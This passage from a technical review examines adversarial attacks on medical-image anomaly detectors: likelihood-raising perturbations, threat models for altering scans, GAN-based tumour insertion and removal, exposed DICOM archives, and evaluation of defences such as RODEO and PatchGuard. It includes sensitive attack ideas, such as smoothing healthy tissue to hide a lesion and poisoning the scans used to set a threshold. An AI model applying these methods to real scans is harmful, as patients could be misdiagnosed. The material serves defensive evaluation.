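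Hybrid training might not help prevent false normals, even in principle. It trains the model to give higher likelihoods to slightly altered healthy images, but includes no abnormal images whose likelihood it should keep low. *Provably robust deep generative models* (2020) applies a stricter method to a variational autoencoder, which provides only a lower bound on the likelihood. Training maximises a second lower bound that is certified to hold under perturbation. This also protects against a fall in likelihood, but a guarantee against false normals would need an upper bound on the likelihood of abnormal images.

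Almohsen, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Likelihood Model for Novelty Detection*, do train against both directions. Their model combines an autoencoder with a density over its codes and over the distance between an image and its reconstruction. They assume that the worst perturbation of a normal image moves it directly away from its reconstruction, and that the worst perturbation of an abnormal image moves it directly towards its reconstruction. This lets them create artificial abnormal images by pushing normal ones outwards, so they need no real anomalies. Training then minimises the ratio

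$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta}\,p(x+\delta)\mid x\text{ abnormal}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\,p(x+\delta)\mid x\text{ normal}\right]}$$

which rewards the model for keeping attacked abnormal images improbable and attacked normal images probable.

In their tests, one category of image counted as normal and the others as abnormal. There were equal numbers of normal and abnormal test images, and every one was attacked. The table gives the AUROC for handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). ε is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so its values cannot be compared with grey levels per pixel.

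| ε | Digits, undefended | Digits, defended | Clothes, undefended | Clothes, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 96.6% | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 47.0% | 58.1% | 64.7% | 83.6% |

The defence improved every result without reducing accuracy on unaltered images, but at ε = 3 the defended digit detector was only slightly better than guessing. The test was also lenient, because it moved images along the same line that the training had prepared the model for. Almohsen and colleagues left PGD, which can search in any direction, to future work. Because the test attacked normal and anomalous images at once, the AUROC does not separate missed anomalies from false alarms.

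### Likelihood-raising attacks on a diffusion model

The most detailed study of changes that raise an image's likelihood is *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE* (2023). Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues tried six attacks on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, using 20 samples. The attacker has to trace the gradient back along the whole path from image to noise. They did this in 21 steps for speed, then checked each result with an accurate 1,001-step calculation, which confirmed most of the likelihood gains.

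They also measured each image's complexity by how well it compressed as a PNG file. The table gives their published examples for an unaltered photograph and four of the attacks. A higher log-likelihood means a more probable image.

| Image | Log-likelihood per dimension (nats) | PNG size (bytes per value) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 2.33 | 0.802 |
| Attack within about 8 grey levels | 3.49 | 0.783 |
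| Same bound, with a reward for fine detail | 2.18 | 0.876 |
| Attack with no bound | 3.72 | 0.603 |
| Attack on the noise code | 6.69 | 0.400 |

The attack limited to 8 grey levels worked by making the photograph smoother. Without a limit, the attack produced images of a single colour, to which other generative models also assign a high likelihood. The attack on the noise code alters the noise that corresponds to an image and runs the equation backwards, which can change the picture completely, as when a vehicle became the silhouette of a cat.

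The other two attacks started in random regions of image space, and neither reached the average likelihood of a real photograph. The noise image that Pope and colleagues attacked also remained less likely than the average photograph.

Arvinte and colleagues call the diffusion likelihood robust because no attack produced an image that was both highly probable and highly complex. But the attack still raised the likelihood near an ordinary photograph, in the printed example by 1.16 nats per dimension (about 3,600 nats in total). The attacked image was also slightly smoother, but that would do little to protect a hospital that relied on the likelihood alone.

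Arvinte and colleagues suggest subtracting a scaled measure of complexity from the score, as Serrà and colleagues do, and argue that the corrected score could safely support detection under attack. Their own example gives reason to doubt this, because the attack improved the likelihood by the equivalent of 1.67 bits per dimension but shrank the PNG file by only 0.15. With both quantities in bits, as in Serrà and colleagues' method, the correction would cancel about a tenth of the gain. A larger scaling factor would cancel more but would also make the detector depend mainly on file size. An attacker who knew about the correction could also target the corrected score directly, which Arvinte and colleagues did not try.

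Attacking a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, which offers some protection for now. Arvinte and colleagues needed about 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory on a professional graphics card for each step, and an attack ran for up to 500 steps, or nearly five hours, on a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels. But they also found that, in random regions, they could attack only the density of the final noise and ignore the part of the likelihood that measures how the paths spread apart. This worked about as well and converged more reliably, so an attack that needs less computation may be possible.

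Smoothing could plausibly hide disease from a likelihood-based detector. A scan's likelihood depends on the fine texture of the whole image as well as on the lesion, so an attacker could slightly smooth the healthy tissue and leave the tumour unchanged. No 2025 or 2026 study of attacks on image densities seems to have tested this. A developer could start with plain denoising, which needs no access to the model. If a mild filter moves diseased scans below the anomaly threshold while their lesions remain visible, the detector is vulnerable to smoothing, and no PGD attack is needed to show it.

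## Working out who could alter a scan and what false diagnosis would follow

An attack on a likelihood score matters only if somebody can alter a scan and has a reason to. A hospital therefore needs a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, what they can change, what they know about the detector and who looks at the scan afterwards. Published threat models mostly concern classifiers trained to recognise a named disease, but most of the motives and the places where someone could alter a scan are the same for a likelihood-based detector.

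### What an attacker would gain

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) looked at financial motives in the American health system. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) added political and personal motives.

| Attacker and aim | Error needed | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor paid per procedure wants to justify needless operations | False alarm | A court sentenced a Florida dermatologist to 22 years after more than 3,000 needless procedures, none of which required an attack on images | Finlayson and colleagues |
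| An insurer wants to pay for fewer operations | False normal | Hypothetical | Finlayson and colleagues |
| A drug company wants tumours to seem smaller in a trial | False normal | Hypothetical | Finlayson and colleagues |
| A patient wants a payout for a faked injury | False alarm | Hypothetical | Mirsky and colleagues |
| A criminal alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which | Either | Hypothetical, though ransomware attacks on hospitals are common | Mirsky and colleagues |
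| A rival wants to sabotage research | Either | Hypothetical | Mirsky and colleagues |
| Someone wants a political candidate to withdraw | False alarm | Hypothetical | Mirsky and colleagues |
| Someone wants a patient to die of an untreated disease | False normal | Hypothetical | Mirsky and colleagues |

Later work mostly repeats these motives. For example, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) list insurance fraud and a loss of confidence in medical AI as possible results of such attacks in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*. In June 2026, Recamara reported in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* that health insurers were strengthening their defences against synthetic fraud. This suggests that insurers take the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone has altered a scan.

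An unsupervised detector suits some of these aims poorly because it flags a scan as unusual without naming a disease. An insurer could hardly use it to approve a particular operation, but a flag could still justify another test. Finlayson and colleagues point out that doctors often use a positive chest X-ray to justify a CT scan or a biopsy, and these procedures bring in more money.

### What an attacker can change

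A scan passes through several computers between the patient and the diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish files at rest, in the hospital's archive or on a radiologist's computer, from files in motion, crossing the network or loading into a viewing program. Finlayson and colleagues add the camera as another place where images could be altered. An eye doctor could fix a patterned patch to the lens, which would alter every image before any computer stored it.

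The changes an attacker can make to a scan depend largely on whether the detector and the radiologist use the same copy. If they do, the change has to be invisible or look like real anatomy. If the hospital sends the detector a separate copy, an attacker with access to only that copy could replace it with another person's healthy scan, and the radiologist would never see the substitute. The attacker would then have no reason to limit the perturbation to a few grey levels.

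An attacker could also interfere before the detector goes into use. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* distinguishes poisoning, which alters the training data, from evasion, which alters the images given to a trained model. An attacker could poison an unsupervised detector by adding diseased scans to the training scans labelled healthy, so that the model learns to treat the disease as normal.

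The scans used to set the threshold may be an easier target. Suppose a hospital scores 200 supposedly healthy scans and sets the threshold so that ten of them (5%) exceed it. If 20 of the 200 contain a certain kind of lesion, and all 20 score higher than the other 180, the threshold falls in the middle of the lesion scores. The detector would then miss about half of all such lesions, even though nobody had altered the patients' own scans or the model.

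### What an attacker has to know

Finlayson and colleagues measured how much knowing the model helps an attacker. They attacked three classifiers, one each for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, which were 88% to 95% accurate on unaltered images. With full access to each classifier, they used PGD to reduce its accuracy to 0%. When they instead calculated the perturbations on a different model and tested them on the original classifiers, accuracy fell to 0.01% for eye disease, 15.1% for collapsed lungs and 37.9% for melanoma.

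Keeping a model secret therefore gives some protection, but these results don't show how much. The substitute model had the same architecture as its target, whereas a real attacker might have to guess the architecture. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *LatAtk* that most attacks on medical classifiers assume a known model and work poorly against unknown ones. Secrecy would not help against plain smoothing, or against an attacker who makes a diseased scan look healthy to everyone.

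### Perturbations and realistic edits

A perturbation changes the detector's score without visibly changing the scan, while a realistic edit changes what the scan shows, for example by replacing a tumour with healthy-looking tissue. The consequences for a patient can be very different, even if the detector makes the same error.

If a patient's chest CT shows a 14 mm lung nodule, large enough to suggest cancer, an attacker could add a perturbation that lowers the scan's anomaly score below the threshold. The patient may then wait longer for a diagnosis, but a radiologist who opens the scan will still see the nodule. The main danger is therefore in hospitals that file low-scoring scans as normal without anyone reading them.

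If the attacker instead removes the nodule from the scan, the radiologist sees what looks like a healthy lung and reports no disease, and the patient goes home. Any evidence of the error is then outside the image, in an earlier scan, a blood test or the patient's symptoms.

The difference is just as large for a healthy patient. A perturbation that triggers a false alarm takes up some reading time and perhaps leads to a needless test. An edit that adds a nodule could lead to a biopsy or an operation. Even if later tests find no cancer, the patient may have spent weeks believing they had it.

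In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues argue that an expert should catch a perturbation easily, because the program's answer doesn't match what the image plainly shows. That is less true of borderline cases. Finlayson and colleagues note that specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis, so an attacker could perturb only images on which either answer seems reasonable. A dishonest clinic could do this repeatedly, and a reviewer looking at any one image would find no clear error.

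### How often edited scans deceive people and programs

Mirsky and colleagues tested realistic edits to lung CT scans. Their system, CT-GAN, uses generative adversarial networks to fill in a small block of the scan so it fits the surrounding anatomy. One network adds cancerous nodules and another removes them.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any were fake. Mirsky and colleagues had added cancer to 30 of the scans and removed it from another 30. The remaining 20 were controls, ten genuine healthy scans and ten genuine cancer scans, on which the radiologists made one error in 60 readings. The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them another 20 scans, five of each kind. They also ran the scans through a deep-learning program that had won a million-dollar competition in lung cancer detection.

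The table shows how often each reader gave the diagnosis that the attacker wanted.

| Reader | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 99% | 90–94% |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% | 87% |
| Detection program, first 80 scans | 100% | 87–100% |

The ranges reflect inconsistent figures in the paper. According to its summary, the radiologists accepted 94% of the removals and the program was wrong every time, but in the detailed results the radiologists accepted them in 81 of 90 readings and the program was wrong on 26 of 30 scans. The results section also gives higher figures after the warning, 70% and 90%, apparently because they include the program's results in the average.

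The warning helped the radiologists much more with added cancers than with removed ones. A suspicious reader can examine an added nodule, but removing one leaves only ordinary-looking tissue. The figures after the warning are imprecise because they come from just 15 readings of each kind. The radiologists also mistook some genuine findings for fakes, which suggests that general suspicion would have serious drawbacks as a defence.

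The radiologists agreed that about a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them required follow-up.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in mammography. They trained one network to insert signs of cancer into mammograms and another to remove them, then tested the edited images on a classifier that had an AUROC of 82% on unaltered ones. Of the 363 images the classifier had first judged correctly, it misclassified 251 (69.1%) after editing. Removal worked in 42 of 44 cases and insertion in 209 of 319.

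Five breast radiologists then tried to tell real mammograms from edited ones. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and years of experience did not predict who did best. After studying 100 pairs of real and edited images, two improved clearly, one became worse and two hardly changed. The images had lower resolution than ordinary mammograms, and the radiologists saw no clinical notes or earlier scans, so the results may not match performance in a clinic.

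Image generators can now also produce whole X-rays. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports a 2026 study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT or RoentGen, a generator of chest X-rays. Before they knew the study's purpose, 41% of the radiologists (apparently seven of the 17) noticed that some images were artificial. Once warned, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* adds that they diagnosed real and fake images with about the same accuracy, around 92%, so the fakes showed convincing signs of disease. A generated X-ray could support a false insurance claim, but using one to change an existing patient's diagnosis would be riskier because its anatomy might not match the patient's earlier images.

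### Why a robust likelihood would pass a removed tumour

Adversarial training can't prevent realistic edits from fooling a detector, because even a detector unaffected by perturbations would classify a scan as normal if someone had cleanly removed the tumour from it.

Divide the scan x into the block b that the attacker replaces and the surrounding anatomy c. The log-likelihood is then

$$\log p(x)=\log p(c)+\log p(b\mid c)$$

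A tumour lowers the second term, because tumour tissue is improbable in a healthy lung. CT-GAN's removal network learned to fill in missing blocks from samples that contained no nodule larger than 3 mm. In effect, it learned to draw b from roughly the same distribution that the detector uses to score it. If the network does this well, the second term rises to a value typical of healthy tissue and the first term doesn't change. A more accurate model of healthy anatomy would not help detect the removal, since it would also assign a high probability to healthy-looking tissue.

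The two-pixel detector with a correlation of 0.9 shows the difference between a perturbation that hides an abnormality from the detector and an edit that removes it. The detector's threshold is 7.92, and the abnormal image (110, 80) has an NLL of 30.71. A perturbation with ε = 9 moves the image to (119, 71) and reduces the NLL to 7.36, so the detector passes it as normal, although pixel 2 is still 2.2 standard deviations too bright. An edit that removes the bright spot gives (110, 65), with an NLL of 5.45.

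A robust detector should still flag (119, 71), because the image differs only slightly from an abnormal one. But it can't flag (110, 65) without also flagging every healthy person whose scan has those values. The score depends only on the pixels, and these pixels match a probable healthy scan, so the detector misdiagnoses the patient even though it scores the image correctly.

The same applies to an added tumour. The edited scan really does look diseased, so a good detector should flag it.

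Real edits leave more traces than the one in this example. One of Mirsky and colleagues' radiologists noticed some noise where a cancer had been removed, and such traces might affect a likelihood score that is sensitive to fine texture. Neither they nor Zhou and colleagues scored their edited images with a likelihood model, so these studies don't show how often this would happen. A forger could also reduce the traces. The dependable way to catch a clean edit is to check whether the file has changed since the scanner produced it, for example with a digital signature.

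### The case for doubting the threat

Someone who can change a stored scan can often do something simpler, such as deleting it, swapping it for another patient's, changing the detector's output or rewriting the radiologist's report. Extortionists already make money without changing what a scan shows. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 ransomware attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare, which forced hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances.

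Finlayson and colleagues argue that a fraudster might have reason to perturb a patient's image rather than swap it for another. X-rays, eye scans and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so a program could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and reject a substitute. A perturbed image would pass this check because it still shows the right person. The argument is sound where such checks exist, but it doesn't explain why an attacker inside the hospital wouldn't change the score or the report instead.

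Perturbing a scan makes most sense for someone who controls the image but not the detector that scores it. Examples are a clinic that sends its own scans to an insurer and a company that submits trial images to a regulator. Neither would need to break into any system to alter the images. A hospital that runs a detector on its own patients' scans is at less risk from such attackers.

Crude edits also tend to fail. Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made nodules into ten healthy scans, and one radiologist identified all ten as fake but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. This objection has weakened since 2019, however. The 2026 X-ray study used a general-purpose chatbot to make some of its fakes.

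Another objection is that a radiologist usually looks at the scan too. Where a person still reads every scan, this protects well against perturbations but much less against realistic edits.

Hiding a small lesion may not require an attack. In the earlier calculation for head CT, a 20 cm³ lesion barely changed the whole scan's score. A 14 mm nodule has a volume of only about 1.4 cm³, so a detector that relied on a similar total score would probably miss it. The detectors most worth attacking are those that score small regions and would otherwise find the disease.

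### Known incidents and exposed archives

In 2021, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* observed that adversarial attacks had so far interested mainly computer scientists, but predicted that real attackers would follow. The 2026 news reports on fake X-rays still describe experiments and warnings, not a patient harmed by an altered scan. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successfully altered scan looks like an ordinary one and the resulting misdiagnosis would look like an ordinary medical error.

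The evidence that outsiders can reach medical imaging systems is much better. In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues searched the internet for services that use DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. They found 6,646 apparent services and removed 2,625 as decoys or other noise. Of the rest, 42 refused a connection and 3,979 accepted one without encryption or a password.

Huq and Alves had found a similar number in November and December 2025: 3,627 exposed servers in more than 100 countries, a third of them in the United States (*A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*). Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) counted more than 30 systems in Britain.

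These figures do not show how many scans an outsider could alter. Yaben and colleagues sent only a harmless connection test, because trying to read or change patients' records would have been unethical. They presume that a service that accepts a stranger's connection would usually also let the stranger retrieve and store images. But they could match only 256 of the 3,979 services to known archive products, so the number that hold scans awaiting a diagnosis is unknown. Fewer than 5% of services showed a meaningful improvement in the month after their operators were warned.

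In *DICOMHawk*, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026) ran decoy image servers on a university network and in commercial data centres from June 2025 to August 2026 to see what attackers do with such access. The decoys recorded 9,889 DICOM sessions, most of which ended without a command. Visitors searched the patient records 26 times, but 15 of those searches came from a single university address and were probably research. Visitors retrieved images once. An outsider would put an altered scan into the archive by uploading it, and nobody uploaded an image.

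The few intruders who reached the records seem to have wanted to read them. However, the decoys were not in hospitals, and an attacker targeting a particular patient would have had no reason to visit them. The experiment also could not detect a clinic or trial sponsor that altered its own scans before sending them to someone else's program.

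## Testing medical detectors under attack, with and without defences

A developer has to attack a detector to find out how easily an attacker could fool it. The developer slightly changes healthy and diseased scans to push each scan's score in the wrong direction, then counts the wrong decisions. The same procedure works for likelihoods, reconstruction errors and feature distances. Few tests on medical images have been published, and most concern scores other than likelihoods, but detectors without a defence fail almost completely in all of them.

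### Choosing ε in clinical units

Published tests usually set ε to 2/255 or 8/255, which is 2 or 8 grey levels in an 8-bit image. A CT scanner measures Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Software then maps a chosen range of HU, called the window, onto the grey scale. The size of the change in HU is ε multiplied by the width of the window, so the same ε is a larger change when the window is wider.

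| Range mapped onto the grey scale | Largest change at ε = 2/255 | Largest change at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain window, 80 HU | 0.6 HU | 2.5 HU |
| Soft-tissue window, 400 HU | 3 HU | 13 HU |
| Lung window, 1,500 HU | 12 HU | 47 HU |
| Full 12-bit range, 4,096 HU | 32 HU | 129 HU |

Fresh blood is roughly 30 HU brighter than the brain around it. If a detector takes the full HU range as input, an attacker with ε = 8/255 could erase a haemorrhage, which would be a realistic edit rather than a perturbation. In the brain window, the same ε leaves the haemorrhage visible, but it could still hide an early stroke, which may darken the tissue by only a few HU.

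An attacker can brighten a dark lesion while darkening its surroundings, so the contrast can shrink by 2ε. The developer should therefore keep 2ε well below the contrast of the faintest lesion the detector is meant to find, and ask radiologists to confirm that they read the altered scans the same way as the originals. MRI intensities have no fixed units, so ε could be set as a multiple of the noise in a uniform region of the scan.

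CT files usually store whole-number HU values, so an attacker cannot save a change of 0.6 HU. The developer should therefore alter the stored values, round them, and repeat all the preprocessing before scoring. In wide windows, an attacker can choose from more values in the stored file than in an 8-bit image. At ε = 8/255 in the lung window, each voxel can take 95 values instead of 17.

Testing a detector at a single value of ε gives little information about it. It is better to test several values, starting from zero, and to add random noise of the same size as a control. If the noise harms detection as much as the attack does, the detector has a problem with ordinary image quality.

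### Attacking healthy and diseased scans in opposite directions

The standard attack is again projected gradient descent (PGD). Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Killing It with Zero-Shot*, adapt it to anomaly detectors by adding a sign, y, that depends on the true label. With the projection onto the bound written out, each step is

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\left(x_t+\alpha\,y\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x S(x_t)\right)$$

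where S is the anomaly score, y is +1 for a healthy scan and −1 for a diseased one. The attack raises the scores of healthy scans and lowers those of diseased scans. It needs to know which scans are diseased, but a real attacker who wants to hide a tumour knows that the tumour is there.

Testing a detector with a weak attack can make it look safer than it is. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, use 1,000 steps and start each attack from ten random points within the bound. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) presents a defended detector called COBRA, whose AUROC on ImageNet photographs was 85.2% without an attack, 71.4% after a single-step attack, and 57.0% after PGD with 1,000 steps.

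AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, is a useful second test because one of its attacks works without gradients and can succeed where a misleading gradient causes PGD to fail. AutoAttack was designed for classifiers, and one part of it assumes at least three output classes, whereas a detector outputs only one score. The COBRA paper replaces this part with PGD.

The AutoAttack bundle should in principle do at least as much damage as PGD alone, but the adapted version sometimes does less. RODEO's AUROC on brain MRI was 68.4% under PGD and 70.5% under AutoAttack. A developer should run both and report the lower figure.

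### What an AUROC of 0 means

An AUROC of 0 means that the detector ranks every normal scan as more anomalous than every abnormal one. It still responds to the image, but the attacker controls whether the score rises or falls. Inverting the score would not help, because the attacker would then push every score in the opposite direction.

A hospital cannot tell from an AUROC near 0 which kind of error to expect. Suppose the scores of healthy scans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of diseased scans follow one with a mean of 2. A threshold of 1.64 gives false alarms on 5% of healthy scans. The table shows the effect of an attack that moves the scores by a fixed amount.

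| Attack | AUROC | False alarms | Disease detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 5% | 64% |
| Healthy scans up by 1, diseased scans down by 1 | 50% | 26% | 26% |
| Healthy scans up by 3, diseased scans down by 3 | 0.2% | 91% | 0.4% |
| Diseased scans down by 3 | 24% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Healthy scans up by 5 | 2% | almost 100% | 64% |

In the bottom row, the AUROC is close to 0 although the attack has not hidden any cases of disease. When only the diseased scans are attacked, the AUROC is higher, at 24%, yet the detector misses nearly every case of disease. Attacking both groups also gives a lower AUROC than attacking one. According to the RODEO paper, this is one reason its figures for some earlier detectors are worse than those their developers had published.

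A real attacker is likely to alter a few scans, and the hospital will compare their scores with a threshold it set beforehand. The most useful results are therefore the share of attacked diseased scans that the detector misses at that threshold and the share of attacked healthy scans that it flags.

None of the main medical results in these papers separate missed abnormalities from false alarms. The COBRA paper comes closest, with a test on photographs of skin that sets the threshold to catch 95% of the abnormal images and measures the false alarm rate. Under attack, this rate rose from 30.1% to 52.7% for COBRA and from 28.4% to 98.0% for Transformaly, an undefended detector. But the test resets the threshold after the attack to keep detection at 95%, which a hospital could not do.

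### Adapting the attack to the defence

Some defences work mainly by making the gradient useless to PGD. An attacker who knows about such a defence can often get around it, so the test has to include an attack designed for the particular detector.

Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, present AdvRAD, a detector that adds random noise to each image. An attacker's gradient changes with the noise, so a single gradient may point the wrong way. They also tried an attack that averages the gradient over 20 draws of the noise. On photographs of industrial products, averaging reduced AdvRAD's average AUROC under attack from 81.3% to 73.9%. In the cashew nut category, it fell from 72.4% to 51.2%.

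Detectors that measure the distance to the nearest stored feature are also hard to test, because the nearest feature can change from one attack step to the next. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, found the resulting gradient too noisy for standard attacks, so they trained a small network to predict the distance and had the attacker follow that network's gradient.

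Two checks can reveal a weak attack. The AUROC under attack should approach 0 as ε becomes very large. It should also never be higher than the AUROC without an attack, because the attack is always allowed to leave the image unchanged. Some of the COBRA results fail the second check. On photographs of carpet, the AUROC was 60.7% without an attack and 84.9% with one, so PGD must have missed changes that were much more damaging. Such figures are upper limits on a detector's robustness, since a better attack could only lower them.

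### The closest medical test of a likelihood

*Killing It with Zero-Shot* includes the most relevant experiment for likelihood scores. It passes each image through ResNet-18, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and fits a Gaussian mixture to the features of normal images. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, so the negative log-likelihood is

$$S(x)=-\log\sum_k w_k\,\mathcal N\!\left(h(x);\mu_k,K_k\right)$$

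where h(x) is the feature vector of image x, and each Gaussian has its own weight, mean and covariance matrix. This is a density over features, like the one in PaDiM, and not a density over pixels.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested the score with two versions of the network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training on photographs. Adversarial training makes small changes to an image move its features less, and they call the resulting features "robust". The table gives the AUROC for four medical collections at ε = 2/255.

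| Images | Ordinary features, unaltered | Ordinary features, PGD | Robust features, unaltered | Robust features, PGD | Robust features, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-CT | 80.6% | 0% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 62.8% |
| Brain MRI | 69.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 47.6% | 44.9% |
| Tumour | 88.6% | 0% | 80.8% | 71.8% | 65.0% |
| Covid-19 | 91.6% | 0% | 74.6% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

With ordinary features, a change of two grey levels per pixel completely reversed the ranking in all four collections. Robust features helped considerably on two of them, but on brain MRI and Covid-19 images, likelihood scores using them did no better than guessing under attack. Robust features also lowered the AUROC on unaltered Covid-19 images by 17 percentage points, which is a large loss for a hospital that may never face an attacker.

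The main weakness seems to be the features rather than the likelihood. Under attack, PatchCore, which measures distances to stored features, fell from 98.5% to 1.5% on Head-CT. A simpler nearest-neighbour score on the ordinary ResNet-18 features fell to 0% on both Head-CT and brain MRI. If a tiny change to the pixels can move the features almost anywhere, any score that depends on those features will probably fail.

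The proposed detector, ZARND, combines robust features with a nearest-neighbour score, the sum of the distances to the k closest normal images. On Head-CT, its AUROC was 89.0% without an attack, 80.1% under PGD and 75.6% under AutoAttack. On brain MRI the figures were 76.8%, 69.6% and 65.7%.

ZARND therefore did better than the defended Gaussian mixture, but part of its advantage may come from the noisy gradients that Khan and Krawczyk describe. The attack in the ZARND paper follows the gradient of the distance directly, from a single random starting point. AutoAttack's gradient-free part gives some reassurance that the advantage is real, but an attack that uses a trained stand-in for the distance would be a more convincing test.

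### Attacks on flows and diffusion models

For normalizing flows, the closest evidence comes from industrial inspection. Cao and colleagues perturbed photographs of products and materials to attack CFlow and FastFlow, two detectors that fit a flow to the features of a pretrained network. At ε = 2/255, CFlow's average AUROC on the MVTec AD collection fell from 96.0% to 0%, and FastFlow's from 98.5% to 2.3%. The highest average AUROC under attack for either detector on any of three collections was 11.7%.

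SimpleSliceNet, the brain MRI detector of Zhang and Mohsenzadeh, has a similar design, with a flow over features from a network trained on ImageNet, and would probably not withstand attacks much better. Its training on noisy copies of healthy features might help a little, but random noise is far easier to withstand than a change an attacker has calculated.

Adversarial training did not make FastFlow robust to attack. On BTAD, a collection of three industrial products, FastFlow's average AUROC under attack was 11.7% without adversarial training and 4.9% with it. Pope and colleagues found that hybrid training stabilised Glow's likelihoods on photographs, but the FastFlow result suggests that developers cannot rely on such training to preserve detection.

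Cao and colleagues also attacked AnoDDPM, a diffusion detector that other researchers had designed for brain tumours. It scores images by reconstruction error, not likelihood. With a shortened denoising procedure, its AUROC on the industrial photographs fell from 83.2% to 35.3%.

A diffusion model can also be a defence, because the noise it adds may mask the attacker's perturbation before the model removes both. Cao and colleagues first used one to clean each image for another detector, CFA. More cleaning removed more of the attack but also more of the defect. At the best setting, CFA's AUROC was only 53.2% under attack, and its AUROC on unaltered images fell from 99.2% to 78.7%. A hospital that denoised scans before scoring them could erase small lesions in the same way.

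AdvRAD avoids this by scoring each image by how much it differs from its cleaned version. If the cleaning removes a defect, the difference grows, which helps detection. AdvRAD's average AUROC on the same photographs was 93.9% without an attack and 81.1% with PGD, but its AUROC fell to about 39% on two of the 15 categories, cables and pills.

Cao and colleagues can also prove a limited form of robustness, which does not depend on how good the test attack is. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image. If a share p of the copies, more than half, falls on one side of the threshold, then the average score stays on that side for every perturbation shorter than

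$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. The longest perturbation in their tests had a Euclidean length of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is only about a tenth of a grey level when spread evenly over a 256 × 256 colour picture. The guarantee is real, but it covers much smaller changes than the PGD tests do.

### Why training on healthy scans leaves diseased ones exposed

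Like hybrid training, adversarial training on healthy images alone does not teach a detector to resist attacks that make abnormal images score as normal. It teaches resistance only to false alarms, because the training includes no attacked abnormal images.

Newer defences avoid this problem by making artificial anomalies out of normal images and attacking those as well. COBRA distorts each normal image, for example by rotating it, shuffling its pieces or pasting part of it somewhere else. It then checks the distorted image's likelihood under a Gaussian mixture, and distorts the image again if it is no less probable than ordinary normal ones. On industrial photographs under attack, COBRA's AUROC was 75.1% with artificial anomalies and 10.8% without them.

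The artificial anomalies have to resemble normal images. The RODEO paper gives a Gaussian argument for this, illustrated here in one dimension. Suppose healthy scans have a mean of 0, diseased scans have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the artificial anomalies also have a mean of 4, the classifier puts its boundary halfway, at 2. Under an attack that moves every scan 0.5 towards the boundary, the classifier flags 6.7% of healthy scans and misses 6.7% of diseased ones.

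If the artificial anomalies are further away, with a mean of 8, the boundary moves to 4. False alarms almost vanish, but the classifier misses 69% of diseased scans under attack and 50% without an attack. Training on anomalies that are too obvious therefore makes a detector miss subtle disease.

RODEO makes its anomalies with a diffusion model and a network that matches images to text. The developer supplies a word for the normal images, such as "screw". RODEO finds related words, such as "nail", and adds phrases such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a normal image, and the diffusion model removes the noise while being guided towards one of those descriptions. A classifier learns to tell these anomalies from normal images through adversarial training on both.

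Under a PGD attack at ε = 2/255, RODEO's AUROC fell from 87.3% to 68.6% on Head-CT and from 79.6% to 58.3% on the Covid-19 images. Adversarial training alone was evidently not enough, because when Mirzaei and colleagues kept the same training but used pure noise as the anomalies, the AUROC on Head-CT under attack was 0.5%. With ImageNet photographs as the anomalies, it was 1.3%.

### PatchGuard

PatchGuard has the best results on medical images. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) trained this detector on artificial anomalies with known outlines.

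To make an anomaly, the method first looks for the main object in a normal image. It runs a pretrained network on the image and three mildly altered copies, then multiplies together the maps of the regions that most influence the network. It picks a random point within the area that stands out and draws a rotated rectangle around it, with a width and height each between 5% and 30% of the image's. It then distorts the contents of the rectangle, for example by warping them or adding heavy noise. The method can use the rectangle's position to label every part of the image as normal or abnormal.

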